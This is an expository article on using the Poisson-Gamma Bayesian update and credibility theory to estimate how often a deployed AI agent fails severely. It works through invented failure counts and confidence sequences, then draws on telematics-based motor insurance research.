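# Estimating how often a deployed AI system fails severely with the Poisson-Gamma update

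## Rates, exposure and sparse counts

The Poisson-Gamma update is a Bayesian method for estimating how often a rare event happens. It uses two additions to turn a count of events and an amount of activity into a probability distribution for the underlying rate. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) describes how motor insurers can use it to revise a driver's risk after every trip. The same arithmetic can estimate how often a deployed AI system, such as a customer-service chatbot or a software agent with access to company accounts, does serious damage. That estimate may be unreliable, because serious incidents are few, usage figures are hard to get, and the system itself may change every few months.

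A *severe failure* is an event that an AI system causes and that meets a harm threshold fixed in advance, such as a financial loss above a stated sum or an injury that needs hospital treatment. The threshold must be set first because almost any system often fails in small ways. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite a case in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a traveller wrong information about bereavement fares. Whether that failure was severe depends on the threshold, and an operator who sets the threshold after reading the complaint can get any count it likes. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, assesses harm after the deployment's controls have acted, so a disastrous command that a permission check blocks is a failure but not yet a harm.

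### Counts and exposure

A count of severe failures grows with use even when the system stays equally safe, so it does not measure risk. Dividing the count by *exposure*, the amount of use during which failures could occur, corrects for this. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The result estimates the *rate*, written λ (lambda), which is the expected number of severe failures per unit of exposure. The unit may be a mile, a task-hour, a tool call or a session, but it must stay the same throughout, and *R-BED* has the analyst fix it before calculating anything.

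Self-driving cars show how much dividing by exposure can matter, because California required companies testing them to report their mileage. Pan and colleagues analysed disengagements, the moments when a test car leaves autonomous mode (which are not crashes), from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224, the most of the four companies in the data, and Zoox had 58. Per thousand miles, however, Waymo had the lowest rate, at 0.083, and Zoox the highest, at 0.593, about seven times as large. These rates still don't rank the cars fairly, because they depend on the roads as well as the system. Companies chose their own routes and testing strategies, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*.

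The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in an American user rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60 per cent to a third. These estimates extrapolate from OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to all other chatbots, and their direction is more reliable than their levels. Even the direction is uncertain, since a simulation that allowed for the errors gave a weight of only 59 per cent to the conclusion that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell.

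Good exposure data, the denominator of a failure rate, are rare. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles but does not require the distances driven, and it warns that its counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure. IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, has asked NHTSA to require mileage. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. No comparable figures are public for agents and chatbots. Pan and colleagues say that no repository yet records each failure together with the use surrounding it, and they call for one.

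### The Poisson model

A raw rate, failures divided by exposure, does not show how reliable it is. Judging its reliability requires a model of how failures arrive.

Imagine ten million sessions, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of ending in a severe failure. The expected number of failures is one, but the actual number could well be zero, or three. When the sessions are very many and the chance in each is very small, the probability of each outcome depends almost entirely on the product of those two numbers. The formula is the Poisson distribution, which bears the name of the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson:

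P(n failures in exposure E) = (λE)ⁿ e^(−λE) / n!

Here λE is the expected number of failures, e is about 2.718, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, with 0! equal to 1. If the rate is 0.1 per million sessions and the exposure is 10 million sessions, then λE = 1 and the probability of no failures is e^(−1), or 0.37. The probability of one failure is also 0.37, of two 0.18, and of three or more 0.08. An unchanged system is therefore as likely to have a month with one failure as a month with none.

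A *Poisson process* is a stream of events that follows this formula over any stretch of exposure. It rests on three assumptions.

- The rate per unit of exposure is constant, so that a million sessions in May bring the same expected number of failures as a million in March.
- Events are independent: one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely.
- Events come one at a time, never in batches.

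An AI agent could break each of these assumptions. The failure rate would rise if a new trick for getting round the agent's safeguards started to circulate. Failures would not be independent if a corrupted entry in the agent's stored memory caused one failure and then another a week later. Failures would occur together if a faulty change to a tool shared by many customers hit forty of them in the same minute.

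Clusters alone don't prove any of this, since independent events bunch together by chance more often than most people expect. A better check is to divide the variance of the count by its mean. The two are equal in a Poisson process, so the ratio should be close to 1. Pan and colleagues computed such a ratio for the monthly disengagements, after allowing for mileage and a steady trend. It was near enough to 1 for Cruise (1.09) and Zoox (1.12), but higher for Waymo (2.03) and Pony AI (2.99). Under a strict Poisson model, Waymo's cars seemed to be improving slightly, but the improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for the extra scatter.

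That check needs dozens of events to be useful. With only two or three, the analyst has to justify the three assumptions from knowledge of the system.

Because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, its standard deviation is the square root of its expected value. With 100 expected failures, the standard deviation is 10, or 10 per cent of the expected count, but with two it is about 1.4, or about 70 per cent. Severe failures of a single AI system should usually be few, so their counts will vary widely relative to the expected value.

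### An agent with two failures

Consider an invented AI agent that carries out office tasks for paying customers. Its operator has fixed a harm threshold and counts exposure in millions of sessions. After three months the developer replaces the agent with a new version. The record of the old one is short:

| Month | Sessions (millions) | Severe failures | Raw rate (per million sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
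| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All three | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

The raw rate rises from 0 to 0.2 and then falls to 0.1, but chance alone could explain these changes. If the true rate were 0.11 throughout, the agent would have a 72 per cent chance of no severe failures in the first month, a 32 per cent chance of exactly one in the second and a 37 per cent chance of exactly one in the third. A manager who looked only at the last column would see a perfect start, an alarming second month and a partial recovery, even if the true rate had never changed. If the second month's failure had come a few days later, just after the month ended, the column would have read 0, 0, 0.2, and the manager would have seen a quite different pattern.

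If the rate was constant, the division into months makes no difference, and all the evidence about the rate is in the total of two failures in 18 million sessions. Even that total leaves the rate quite uncertain. A true rate of 0.03 failures per million sessions would produce two or more failures in that many sessions about one time in ten, and a true rate of 0.3 would produce two or fewer about equally often. It would be rash to rule out either rate, though they differ by a factor of ten.

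### A distribution for the rate

Because so many rates fit the record, the estimate should give a weight to every possible rate, as Bayesian statistics does, rather than a single figure. The *prior* is the probability distribution for the rate before the latest data come in, and the *posterior* is the distribution afterwards. The update multiplies the prior weight of each rate by the probability that this rate would have produced the observed count, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

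In a simplified example, someone believes that the agent's rate is either 0.03 or 0.3 failures per million sessions, with equal probability. Three months of operation then produce exactly two failures in 18 million sessions. By the Poisson formula, this result has a probability of 0.085 under the lower rate and 0.066 under the higher one. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives the lower rate a weight of 56 per cent and the higher rate 44 per cent, only a small change from the initial 50 per cent each.

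Real priors cover a continuous range, and the usual choice for a rate is the *Gamma distribution*, which covers only positive numbers. Gamma(α, β) gives each rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ), and has mean α/β and standard deviation √α/β. You can think of α as a number of past failures and β as past exposure. With exposure in millions of sessions, Gamma(1, 10) is roughly the opinion of someone who has seen one failure in 10 million sessions, and Gamma(10, 100) that of someone who has seen ten in 100 million. Both have a mean of 0.1 per million, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

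A *credible interval* expresses the same difference as a range. It contains a stated share of the distribution's probability, and a 90 per cent interval commonly runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Given the prior and the data, the rate has a 90 per cent probability of being inside that interval. For Gamma(1, 10) the interval runs from 0.005 to 0.30 per million, so the upper end is nearly sixty times the lower. For Gamma(10, 100) it runs from 0.054 to 0.157 per million, a ratio of about three. The Gamma is popular because it is convenient, since with Poisson counts the posterior is another Gamma that can be found with just the two additions.

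People often confuse how high the failure rate is with how many failures to expect next quarter. A regulator deciding whether a system exceeds some limit needs to know the rate. An insurer also has to consider the number of claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, bases its prices on severity times probability times usage. Even an insurer that knew the rate exactly would not know how many failures will occur, because that also depends on chance.

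Suppose the operator of an agent expects 30 million sessions next quarter. If it knew the rate was exactly 0.1 severe failures per million sessions, it would expect three, and the Poisson formula would give a 5 per cent chance of none and about a one in 900 chance of ten or more. Suppose instead that the operator knows the rate only as a Gamma(1, 10) distribution. The expected number is still three, but the true rate could easily be 0.02 or 0.25 per million. Averaging the forecast over all possible rates gives a negative binomial distribution, in which the chance of no failures rises to 25 per cent and the chance of ten or more to nearly 6 per cent. An operator that used only the average rate in the Poisson formula would understate the chance of ten or more failures about fiftyfold. Both calculations also leave out uncertainty about the number of sessions, which is itself a guess.

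All of this assumes that next quarter's system is the same one that produced the record, which is not true of the invented agent. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, describe AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, whose developers aim for each version to outperform the last. That aim doesn't show that severe failures become rarer. Pan and colleagues take the stricter view that evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change.

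Frequent updates make two assumptions especially doubtful. The first is *stationary exposure*, which means that the mix of uses in a million sessions stays the same over time. If customers give the new version longer and riskier jobs because it is more capable, a session no longer represents the same exposure. The second is a *shared baseline*, a prior or severity scale that an analyst estimates from a group, such as earlier versions or rival products, and applies to every member. A common origin is weak support for sharing a baseline. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, two systems built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model) can fail in radically different ways, depending on their guardrails, prompts, retrieval methods and the setting in which they work.

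## The Gamma posterior, step by step

The update multiplies the Gamma prior's weight for each rate, λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ), by the *likelihood* of that rate, which is the Poisson probability of the observed record, (λE)ⁿ e^(−λE) / n!. Only the parts that contain λ can shift weight from one rate to another, so Eⁿ and n! drop out of the comparison and λⁿ e^(−λE) remains. The product is

λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) × λⁿ e^(−λE) = λ^(α+n−1) e^(−(β+E)λ)

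The right-hand side has the same form as the prior, with α + n in place of α and β + E in place of β. The whole update is therefore

Gamma(α, β) → Gamma(α + n, β + E)

A prior is *conjugate* when its posterior belongs to the same family, as it does here. The National Academies' *Technical Details on Combining Information in Estimation* applies the same update rule to hardware that fails n times in t miles of testing, adding n to one parameter and t to the other.

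### Three months of the agent's record

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical agent starts from Gamma(1, 2), the equivalent of one past failure in two million sessions. The agent then has 0 failures over 3 million sessions in the first month, 1 failure over 5 million in the second, and 1 failure over 10 million in the third. Another operator might reasonably choose a different prior, and with so few failures the choice noticeably affects the estimate.

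| Time | Distribution | Mean (per million sessions) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Gamma(1, 2) | 0.50 | 0.013 to 1.84 |
| After month 1 | Gamma(1, 5) | 0.20 | 0.005 to 0.74 |
| After month 2 | Gamma(2, 10) | 0.20 | 0.024 to 0.56 |
| After month 3 | Gamma(3, 20) | 0.15 | 0.031 to 0.36 |

The raw monthly rates were 0, 0.2 and 0.1, but the posterior means move much less. The first month had no failures, which lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0.2 but not to zero. In the second month the operator expected 5 × 0.2 = 1 failure and saw one, so the mean stays at 0.2 and only the interval changes. In the third month the operator expected two failures and saw one, so the mean falls.

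An operator who updated only once, at the end, with 2 failures in 18 million sessions, would go from Gamma(1, 2) to Gamma(3, 20). Updating month by month gives the same result, in any order, because multiplying the monthly likelihoods adds up the failures and the exposures in the exponents. For this update, the operator therefore needs to keep only the total failures and total sessions, not the logs.

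The final interval is wide, with an upper end almost twelve times its lower end. A customer who runs a million sessions a year could expect a severe failure about every three years at the upper end and about every thirty at the lower. If a regulator had set a limit of 0.3 severe failures per million sessions, the agent would have only a 6 per cent chance of exceeding it under the posterior. The result is much less conclusive for a limit of 0.1, which the agent has a 68 per cent chance of exceeding.

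The relative precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures, not the number of sessions. The standard deviation of a Gamma distribution divided by its mean is 1/√α, which is 58 per cent for Gamma(3, 20). Another 20 million sessions without a failure would give Gamma(3, 40) and halve every figure in the last row of the table, but the upper end of the interval would still be twelve times the lower end. Reducing the relative standard deviation to 10 per cent would require an α of 100. At 0.15 failures per million sessions, that would take about 650 million more sessions, but the developer replaces the agent after 18 million.

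### The estimate as a weighted average

The posterior mean is (α + n)/(β + E). A little rearrangement turns it into an average of the old estimate α/β and the new raw rate n/E:

posterior mean = (1 − Z) × α/β + Z × n/E, where Z = E/(E + β)

Z is the *credibility weight*, the share of the estimate that comes from the system's own record. For the agent's three months together, Z is 18/20, or 0.9, and the posterior mean is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.15. Z reaches one half when the exposure equals β, which here is 2 million sessions.

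A high weight on the agent's own record doesn't make the estimate precise. That record supplies 90 per cent of the estimate but contains only two failures. In a worked example from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the prior supplies most of the estimate instead. The prior has α = 5.44 and 7.78 million units of time in service, and the new data are one failure in 525,600 units. The raw rate is 1.9 per million units, but the posterior mean is only 0.78 because the new record has a weight of 6 per cent. The relative uncertainty is still smaller than in the agent's estimate, because α has reached 6.44. Whether to trust the NTNU estimate depends almost entirely on where the prior's α of 5.44 came from.

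Jewell's *Credible Means Are Exact Bayesian for Exponential Families* reports that American actuaries proposed the weighted-average formula in the 1920s on heuristic grounds and found the constant corresponding to β by experiment. Jewell credits Arthur Bailey and A. L. Mayerson with later showing that the formula gives the exact Bayesian answer for certain pairs of distributions, including the Gamma and the Poisson.

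*Die rasante Entwicklung der Mathematik in der Versicherung* (Gisler, 2013), a lecture on the growth of insurance mathematics, recounts how a Swiss dispute over premiums gave the Poisson-Gamma model a prominent use. In 1963 Swiss motor insurers wanted to raise their premiums. The head of the supervisory office would agree only if they did something for good drivers and took each driver's own claims into account. The insurers gave the job to the mathematician Fritz Bichsel, who assumed that each driver has a constant claim rate, that claims follow a Poisson distribution and that the rates vary among drivers as a Gamma distribution. In the resulting table, a driver should pay 87 per cent of the standard premium after one year without a claim, 173 per cent after one year with a single claim, and 52 per cent after six years without a claim. A prior of Gamma(1, 6.5), with exposure in years, reproduces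 these numbers, so a driver's own record counts for as much as the prior after six and a half years.

Bichsel gave every driver the same prior, although he knew that claim rates differed between classes of car. Gisler regards this as a sensible shortcut, good enough to be useful. Later, in 1973, Hans Wenger applied a credibility model to industrial fire insurance, but the insurers never used the tariff, partly because it pulled the different risks too strongly towards the overall average.

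Claims have since become so rare that, in Gisler's view, Swiss no-claims discounts no longer have much to do with mathematics. Under the formula, if claims became ten times rarer while drivers still differed as much in proportion, α would stay at 1 and β would rise from 6.5 years to 65, so a driver would need ten times as many years to reach the same credibility weight. Likewise, if an AI operator raises its harm threshold until failures are ten times rarer, the agent needs ten times the exposure. An agent can accumulate exposure far faster than a driver can, but the total is still limited if each version lasts three months.

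Bühlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived the formula without assuming Gamma and Poisson distributions. He showed that the straight-line function of the average past claims that comes closest to the posterior mean, in expected squared error, puts weight n/(n + k) on that average. Here n is the number of periods, and k is the average variance of one risk's results from period to period divided by the variance of the true means across risks. In the Poisson-Gamma case these variances are α/β and α/β², so k equals β. The constant k, which the American actuaries had fitted by experiment, is therefore large when chance produces most of the variation and small when the risks really differ.

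This robustness applies only to the mean. An analyst who doubts the Gamma prior can still defend 0.15 as the best linear estimate, provided that the prior's mean and variance are right. The same argument does not support the interval from 0.031 to 0.36, because the interval depends on the shape of the distribution. An AI operator may care more about the upper end of that interval than about the mean.

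Jewell then asked when the straight line is exactly the posterior mean. The answer was the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Poisson, binomial and normal distributions, with their conjugate priors. The claim was slightly too broad, and Jewell corrected it in *Regularity Conditions for Exact Credibility*. The Poisson-Gamma result doesn't depend on the correction, because the two additions prove it directly. In *Exact Credibility for Weighted Observations*, Kaas, Dannenburg and Goovaerts extended the theorem to observations with unequal weights, such as the agent's months with 3, 5 and 10 million sessions.

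All these versions assume that each risk is what Bühlmann called "homogeneous in time", meaning that its results in every period come from the same distribution. As far as he knew, actuaries had until then allowed risks to differ from one another but had not allowed a single risk to change over time. Bichsel had just begun to allow random changes, and Bühlmann suggested that someone should study trends as well. The assumption is tolerable for a driver over six years but much harder to accept for software under active development.

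### Forecasting the next failures

If the developer postpones the new version and the old agent runs for another 12 million sessions at the same failure rate, the expected number of failures is 12 × 0.15 = 1.8. Averaging the Poisson formula over the posterior gives the probability of each possible number of failures.

Write the posterior as Gamma(a, b) and the coming exposure as m. With its scaling constant included, the posterior density is bᵃ λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a), where Γ(a) extends the factorial to numbers that need not be whole and equals (a − 1)! when a is whole. Multiplying by the Poisson probability of k failures gives a curve proportional to λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+m)λ), which is a Gamma shape again. The area under it is Γ(a + k)/(b + m)^(a+k), and collecting the constants gives the negative binomial distribution:

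P(k failures) = Γ(a + k) / (Γ(a) k!) × (b/(b + m))ᵃ × (m/(b + m))ᵏ

For no failures, this simplifies to (b/(b + m))ᵃ. With a = 3, b = 20 and m = 12, it is (20/32)³, or 0.24. If the operator treated 0.15 as the exact rate, the Poisson formula would give e^(−1.8), or 0.17. The chance of five or more failures is 7.4 per cent when uncertainty about the rate is included and 3.6 per cent when it is ignored.

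The variance is the sum of two terms, ma/b + m²a/b², which here are 1.8 and 1.08. The first is the variance that would remain if the operator knew the rate exactly, and the second comes from not knowing it. The ratio of the second term to the first is m/b, so uncertainty about the rate accounts for a larger share of the variance as the coming exposure m grows. Once m exceeds b, here 20 million sessions, the second term is larger than the first. This is usually the case when an insurer writes a one-year policy based on three months of data.

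### When to stop looking

Nobody fixed the 18 million sessions in advance. The developer may have withdrawn the old version because of the second failure, or because the new one was ready. This doesn't affect the posterior. Under one possible plan, the operator watches exactly 18 million sessions and counts two failures. Under another, it watches until the second failure, which happens to come at 18 million sessions. The likelihood is (18λ)² e^(−18λ)/2 under the first plan and 18λ² e^(−18λ) under the second. Both are proportional to λ² e^(−18λ), so both update Gamma(1, 2) to Gamma(3, 20). In general, a stopping rule that uses only the recorded data multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't contain λ, which cancels when the posterior is rescaled.

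The update assumes that the decision to stop observing depends only on recorded data. If an operator stops because a customer has just reported a severe failure that is not yet in the log, the stopping time carries information about the failure rate that the count leaves out, and the posterior will put too much weight on low rates.

The 95 per cent in a frequentist *confidence interval* is instead a *coverage* rate, the share of imagined repetitions of the study in which the interval would contain the true rate. The analyst must specify when each repetition would stop. For two failures in 18 million sessions, the standard exact interval runs from 0.013 to 0.40 failures per million sessions if the operator fixed the number of sessions in advance, and from 0.013 to 0.31 if the operator planned to stop at the second failure. The upper limit therefore depends on the stopping plan, which may not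 have been written down, even when the data are identical.

Checking the results repeatedly does more harm. An operator might plan to announce that the agent's rate is below 0.1 per million as soon as the usual one-sided 95 per cent upper limit drops below that figure. This happens after 30 million sessions with no failures, 47 million with one, 63 million with two or 78 million with three. If the true rate is exactly 0.1 per million, the announcement is false, and the chance of making it at the first opportunity is the intended 5 per cent. If the operator misses that opportunity and keeps checking, the total chance of a false announcement rises to about 11 per cent by the fourth opportunity and approaches 100 per cent if the checking continues indefinitely.

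A Bayesian operator who starts from Gamma(1, 2) would reach a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 0.1 after only 28 million sessions without a failure, and would make the false announcement a little more often. The posterior offers a different guarantee. Among many agents whose true rates are spread as the prior describes, 5 per cent of those that reach exactly 95 per cent probability will have true rates above the limit, whatever stopping rule the operator used. An auditor who rejects the prior has no reason to accept that guarantee, and an operator who wants good news has a motive to choose a prior that favours low rates.

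An *anytime-valid confidence sequence* is designed for such an auditor. It gives an interval at every moment, and whatever the true rate is, the chance that all the intervals contain it is at least 95 per cent. The operator can therefore look every day and stop for any reason based on the record so far. One construction, which uses the same Gamma distributions, divides the posterior density by the prior density at every rate and keeps the rates where the quotient is above 1/20. At the true rate, the inverse of this quotient behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding twenty coins, so the true rate has at most a one in twenty chance of ever being excluded.

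After the agent's 18 million sessions, this interval runs from 0.005 to 0.51, which is wider than the posterior's 0.031 to 0.36. Excluding a rate of 0.1 takes about 65 million sessions without a failure, compared with 30 million for the ordinary limit. A bad prior widens the interval, so the operator needs more data, but the guarantee still holds as long as the operator fixed the prior beforehand. The extra width seems worth accepting for a figure that an operator watches continuously and publishes when it likes. For an internal estimate that feeds a decision about costs, the posterior is more useful because it attaches probabilities to the rates themselves.

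### Narrowing under a wrong model

The posterior and the confidence sequence both assume that failures arrive as a Poisson process with a constant rate, and neither tests this assumption. The posterior's standard deviation is √(α + n)/(β + E). It shrinks in proportion to 1/√E if failures keep arriving at roughly the same overall pace, whether the failures come independently, in batches or at a rate that has doubled since the spring.

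Suppose an agent has 20 severe failures in 180 million sessions. From the same prior, the posterior is Gamma(21, 182), with a mean of 0.115 failures per million sessions and a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.17. If 2 of the failures came in the first 90 million sessions and 18 in the next 90 million, the raw rates for the two halves are 0.02 and 0.2, both outside the interval. An even split of ten and ten would give the same posterior, because the update uses only the total numbers of failures and sessions.

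A constant rate would produce a split at least that lopsided only about once in 2,500 records, so an operator who had kept the dates would notice it at once. The agent with two failures has too few to reveal a changing rate, but its posterior is at least wide enough to discourage overconfidence. By the time there are enough failures to reveal a change, the interval may already be narrow and in the wrong place.

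## Sequential updating in usage-based motor insurance

Claims are too rare for insurers to learn quickly how risky a driver is, so some motor insurers also count more frequent events. In *usage-based insurance*, the premium depends on how the customer uses the car. A device in the car or a phone app records the driving as *telematics* data. Pay-as-you-drive policies charge for habits such as distance and night driving, while pay-how-you-drive policies charge for driving style, such as sudden braking. The economist William Vickrey argued for linking premiums to vehicle use in 1968, but insurers have invested heavily in telematics only since the early 2000s, according to *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2023).

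*The added value of dynamically updating motor insurance prices* (Henckaerts and Antonio, 2022) describes a Belgian portfolio of about 400,000 policyholders a year. In the 2017 and 2018 records, 95.6 per cent of policyholders had no claim. Young drivers with a telematics box made about 0.105 claims per year of cover, or roughly one a decade. Under Bichsel's prior, where β is 6.5 years, a driver's first year of claims would have a credibility weight of only 13 per cent.

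The same young drivers braked harshly 8.7 times per 100 kilometres and drove about 16,500 kilometres a year, or about 1,400 harsh brakings per driver per year. A relative standard deviation of 10 per cent requires a hundred events. One of these drivers would take nearly a thousand years to produce that many claims, but less than four weeks to produce that many harsh brakings. However, a precise braking rate is useful only to the extent that braking predicts claims.

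An insurer knows the usual rating factors, such as a customer's age and postcode, when the contract starts, but collects telematics data on the customer's driving only while the contract runs. The actuary Michel Denuit and his co-authors therefore argue that driving data should enter the price through credibility updating, as past claims do.

### From an acceleration signal to a driver's index

Jongtaek Lee, Andrei Badescu and Sheldon Lin of the University of Toronto apply the Poisson-Gamma update to driving data, without claims data, in *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment*. Their data come from a public experiment in which six people drove their own cars on two routes near Madrid, a secondary road and a motorway. The drivers followed instructions to drive normally, aggressively (with abrupt manoeuvres and tailgating) or as if drowsy. The 40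 trips lasted about 8 to 20 minutes, and a phone recorded forward acceleration and braking ten times a second.

A plain count of hard braking can miss drowsy driving. On the motorway, Driver 1's normal trip had 41 readings among the most extreme 0.5 per cent of braking in that driver's three trips, and the drowsy trip had only 31. But ten of the drowsy readings were among the most extreme 0.1 per cent, where the normal trip had none. Lee and colleagues therefore wanted an index that depends on how extreme the readings are as well as how many there are.

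The method first turns the acceleration signal into *wavelet coefficients*. Each coefficient measures how sharply the signal changes around one moment, over a chosen length of time. The method uses six lengths, from 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, to pick up both a quick jab at the brake and a sustained hard stop. At each moment it keeps only the strongest of the six coefficients.

This gives 311,381 coefficients, one for every tenth of a second of driving, but neighbouring ones are far from independent. A single hard stop can affect a dozen of them, which the Poisson model would count as separate events. Lee and colleagues therefore thin the data. For each trip, they find the shortest gap at which the correlation between coefficients falls below 0.1 and stays there for three successive gaps. They then keep one coefficient per gap, starting from a random point. The gap averages about eight readings,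 or 0.8 seconds, and 38,219 coefficients remain.

A trip's exposure, E, is the number of coefficients that remain after thinning. Without thinning, both the counts and the exposure would be about eight times as large. The estimated rates would hardly change, but their standard deviations would be nearly three times too small. Thinning doesn't remove all the dependence, since a driver in a hurry may brake hard several times in one minute. The paper proposes grouping nearby extreme readings into single episodes as a future improvement.

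Lee and colleagues build the shared baseline by pooling the thinned coefficients from all 40 trips and fitting one distribution to them. Two bell curves cover ordinary driving, which makes up 95 per cent of the readings. Nine flat blocks, called *severity layers*, cover the tails, four for braking and five for acceleration. The fitting algorithm tries many boundaries between the layers and keeps the set that makes the data most probable, provided that no deeper layer holds a larger share of the readings than a shallower one. The shallowest braking layer holds 1.591 per cent of the readings and the deepest 0.071 per cent.

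Each layer m then receives a weight w_m proportional to (1/π_m)^γ, where π_m is the layer's share of the readings, so rarer layers get more weight. The exponent γ controls how strongly rarity counts and is set to 1.7 here. A reading in the deepest braking layer therefore counts about 200 times as much as one in the shallowest. The deepest layers on the two sides together hold 78 per cent of the total weight but contain only about 60 of the 38,219 readings, so much of the index depends on rare events even though the method starts with plentiful data.

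Every layer also needs a Gamma prior, which Lee and colleagues estimate from the trips themselves. For each trip they divide the layer's count by the exposure. They then *winsorize* these rates, which means replacing the most extreme values with a cut-off such as the 5th or 95th percentile. From the mean and variance of the result they calculate

α = mean² / variance, β = mean / variance

Winsorizing can change the prior considerably. Suppose the rates in some layer have a mean of 0.002 per reading and a standard deviation of 0.004. The prior is then Gamma(0.25, 125), which carries as much weight as 125 readings. If winsorizing halves the standard deviation and leaves the mean unchanged, the prior becomes Gamma(1, 500), which carries as much weight as 500 readings. A trip with 800 readings would have a credibility weight of 86 per cent with the first prior and 62 per cent with the second.

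After each trip, the method adds the layer's count to α and the trip's exposure to β, separately for all nine layers. The driver's index is the weighted sum of the nine posterior means:

index = Σ w_m × α_m / β_m

The results for two drivers on the secondary road show how the index changes. Lee and colleagues chose the order of the trips for illustration.

| Trip added | Driver 1, this trip alone | Driver 1, updated index | Driver 5, this trip alone | Driver 5, updated index |
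|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Aggressive | 19.04 | 11.38 | 58.38 | 23.90 |
| Normal | 5.92 | 8.81 | 4.45 | 14.98 |
| Drowsy | 42.13 | 20.80 | 8.64 | 12.87 |

All values are in ten-thousandths. Driver 1's first trip had only one reading in the tails, and it fell in a lightly weighted layer, so nearly all of the trip's value of 4.05 comes from the prior. The index rises after each risky trip and falls after the normal trip between them.

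Driver 5's drowsy trip was risky, but it lowers the index because it had no readings in the deepest braking layer, while the earlier aggressive trip had four. The update assumes a constant rate, so it averages all the trips. The drivers in the experiment changed their behaviour on request, so the final index describes a mixture of styles in proportions the experimenters chose. An insurer could use such an average if customers mixed their styles in much the same way from year to year.

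### Forty trips and no claims

On the secondary road, the trip index completely separated normal trips from aggressive or drowsy ones. The highest value for a normal trip was 5.96, and the lowest for an aggressive or drowsy trip was 8.64. Lee and colleagues then tested a classifier on all 40 trips, 17 normal and 23 risky. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of risky trips and the percentage of normal trips that it classified correctly. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

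| Input to the classifier | Random groups of trips held out | One driver held out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Total count of tail readings | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| Counts per layer, equal weights | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Counts per layer, rarity weights | 88.2% | 91.3% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the rarity weights. The 91.3 per cent is probably too favourable, because Lee and colleagues tried 20 values of γ in the driver-by-driver test, kept the best one and reported its score from that same test. They also fitted the layers to all 40 trips, including those they later held out. A fair test would apply the finished weights to new drivers.

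"Severity" in this index means statistical rarity, not the size of a loss, as it usually does in insurance, or harm above a threshold, as in a severe failure of an AI system. Rarity depends on the group, and here more than half of the trips were deliberately risky. In a fleet of aggressive drivers, hard braking would be common, so it would receive a low weight.

The validation used no data on claims or crashes. The labels came from the experimenters' instructions to the drivers, so the test shows that the index can distinguish acted aggression and drowsiness from normal driving. Lee and colleagues leave the index's relation to collisions for future work. For an AI agent, the rarity of an action could be a poor guide to its harm. Answering an accounting question in verse is rare but harmless, while a payment to the wrong account may look like any other payment.

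### Evidence from claims

Henckaerts and Antonio did test driving data against claims. They started from a model that predicts how often a customer will claim from about two dozen self-reported features, such as postcode and driving experience. For young drivers with a telematics box, they then multiplied the prediction by a factor based on recorded driving:

updated frequency = baseline frequency × 0.02 × (z₁ + 1)^b₁ × … × (z₄ + 1)^b₄

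The four z's are yearly distance, harsh sideways movements, harsh braking and the share of driving done at night. The exponents b come from fitting the formula to claims. A customer who never drove would pay 2 per cent of the baseline premium. The formula is a regression, not a Poisson-Gamma update, but it includes a measured link between driving and claims, which the Toronto index lacks.

The authors fitted the formula to data from 2017 and 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. It reduced the Poisson deviance, a measure of prediction error for counts, by 2.6 per cent in the fitted years and 1.5 per cent in the test year. These reductions are small partly because most individual claims are due to chance. The ranking of drivers improved more clearly. The Gini index, which is higher when claims are concentrated among the drivers whom the model ranks as risky, rose from 0.136 to 0.207 in the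 test year.

Distance was the most dependable feature. Used alone, it reduced the deviance by 0.91 per cent in the fitted years and 0.88 per cent in the test year. Harsh sideways movements reduced it by 1.15 per cent in the fitted years but only 0.31 per cent in the test year, and harsh braking by 0.85 and 0.29 per cent. *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles* (2022) also describes distance as probably the best telematics predictor, though not enough by itself. Good exposure data may therefore be more useful than an elaborate measure of driving style.

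None of the driving features reliably predicted how much a claim would cost, so Henckaerts and Antonio used them only for claim frequency. They estimated that, with price changes capped at 10 or 20 per cent, the insurer would make 7 to 11 euros more profit per customer than the baseline of 12.45 euros, but would keep fewer customers. These estimates depend on assumptions about how customers respond to price, which they could not test with their data.

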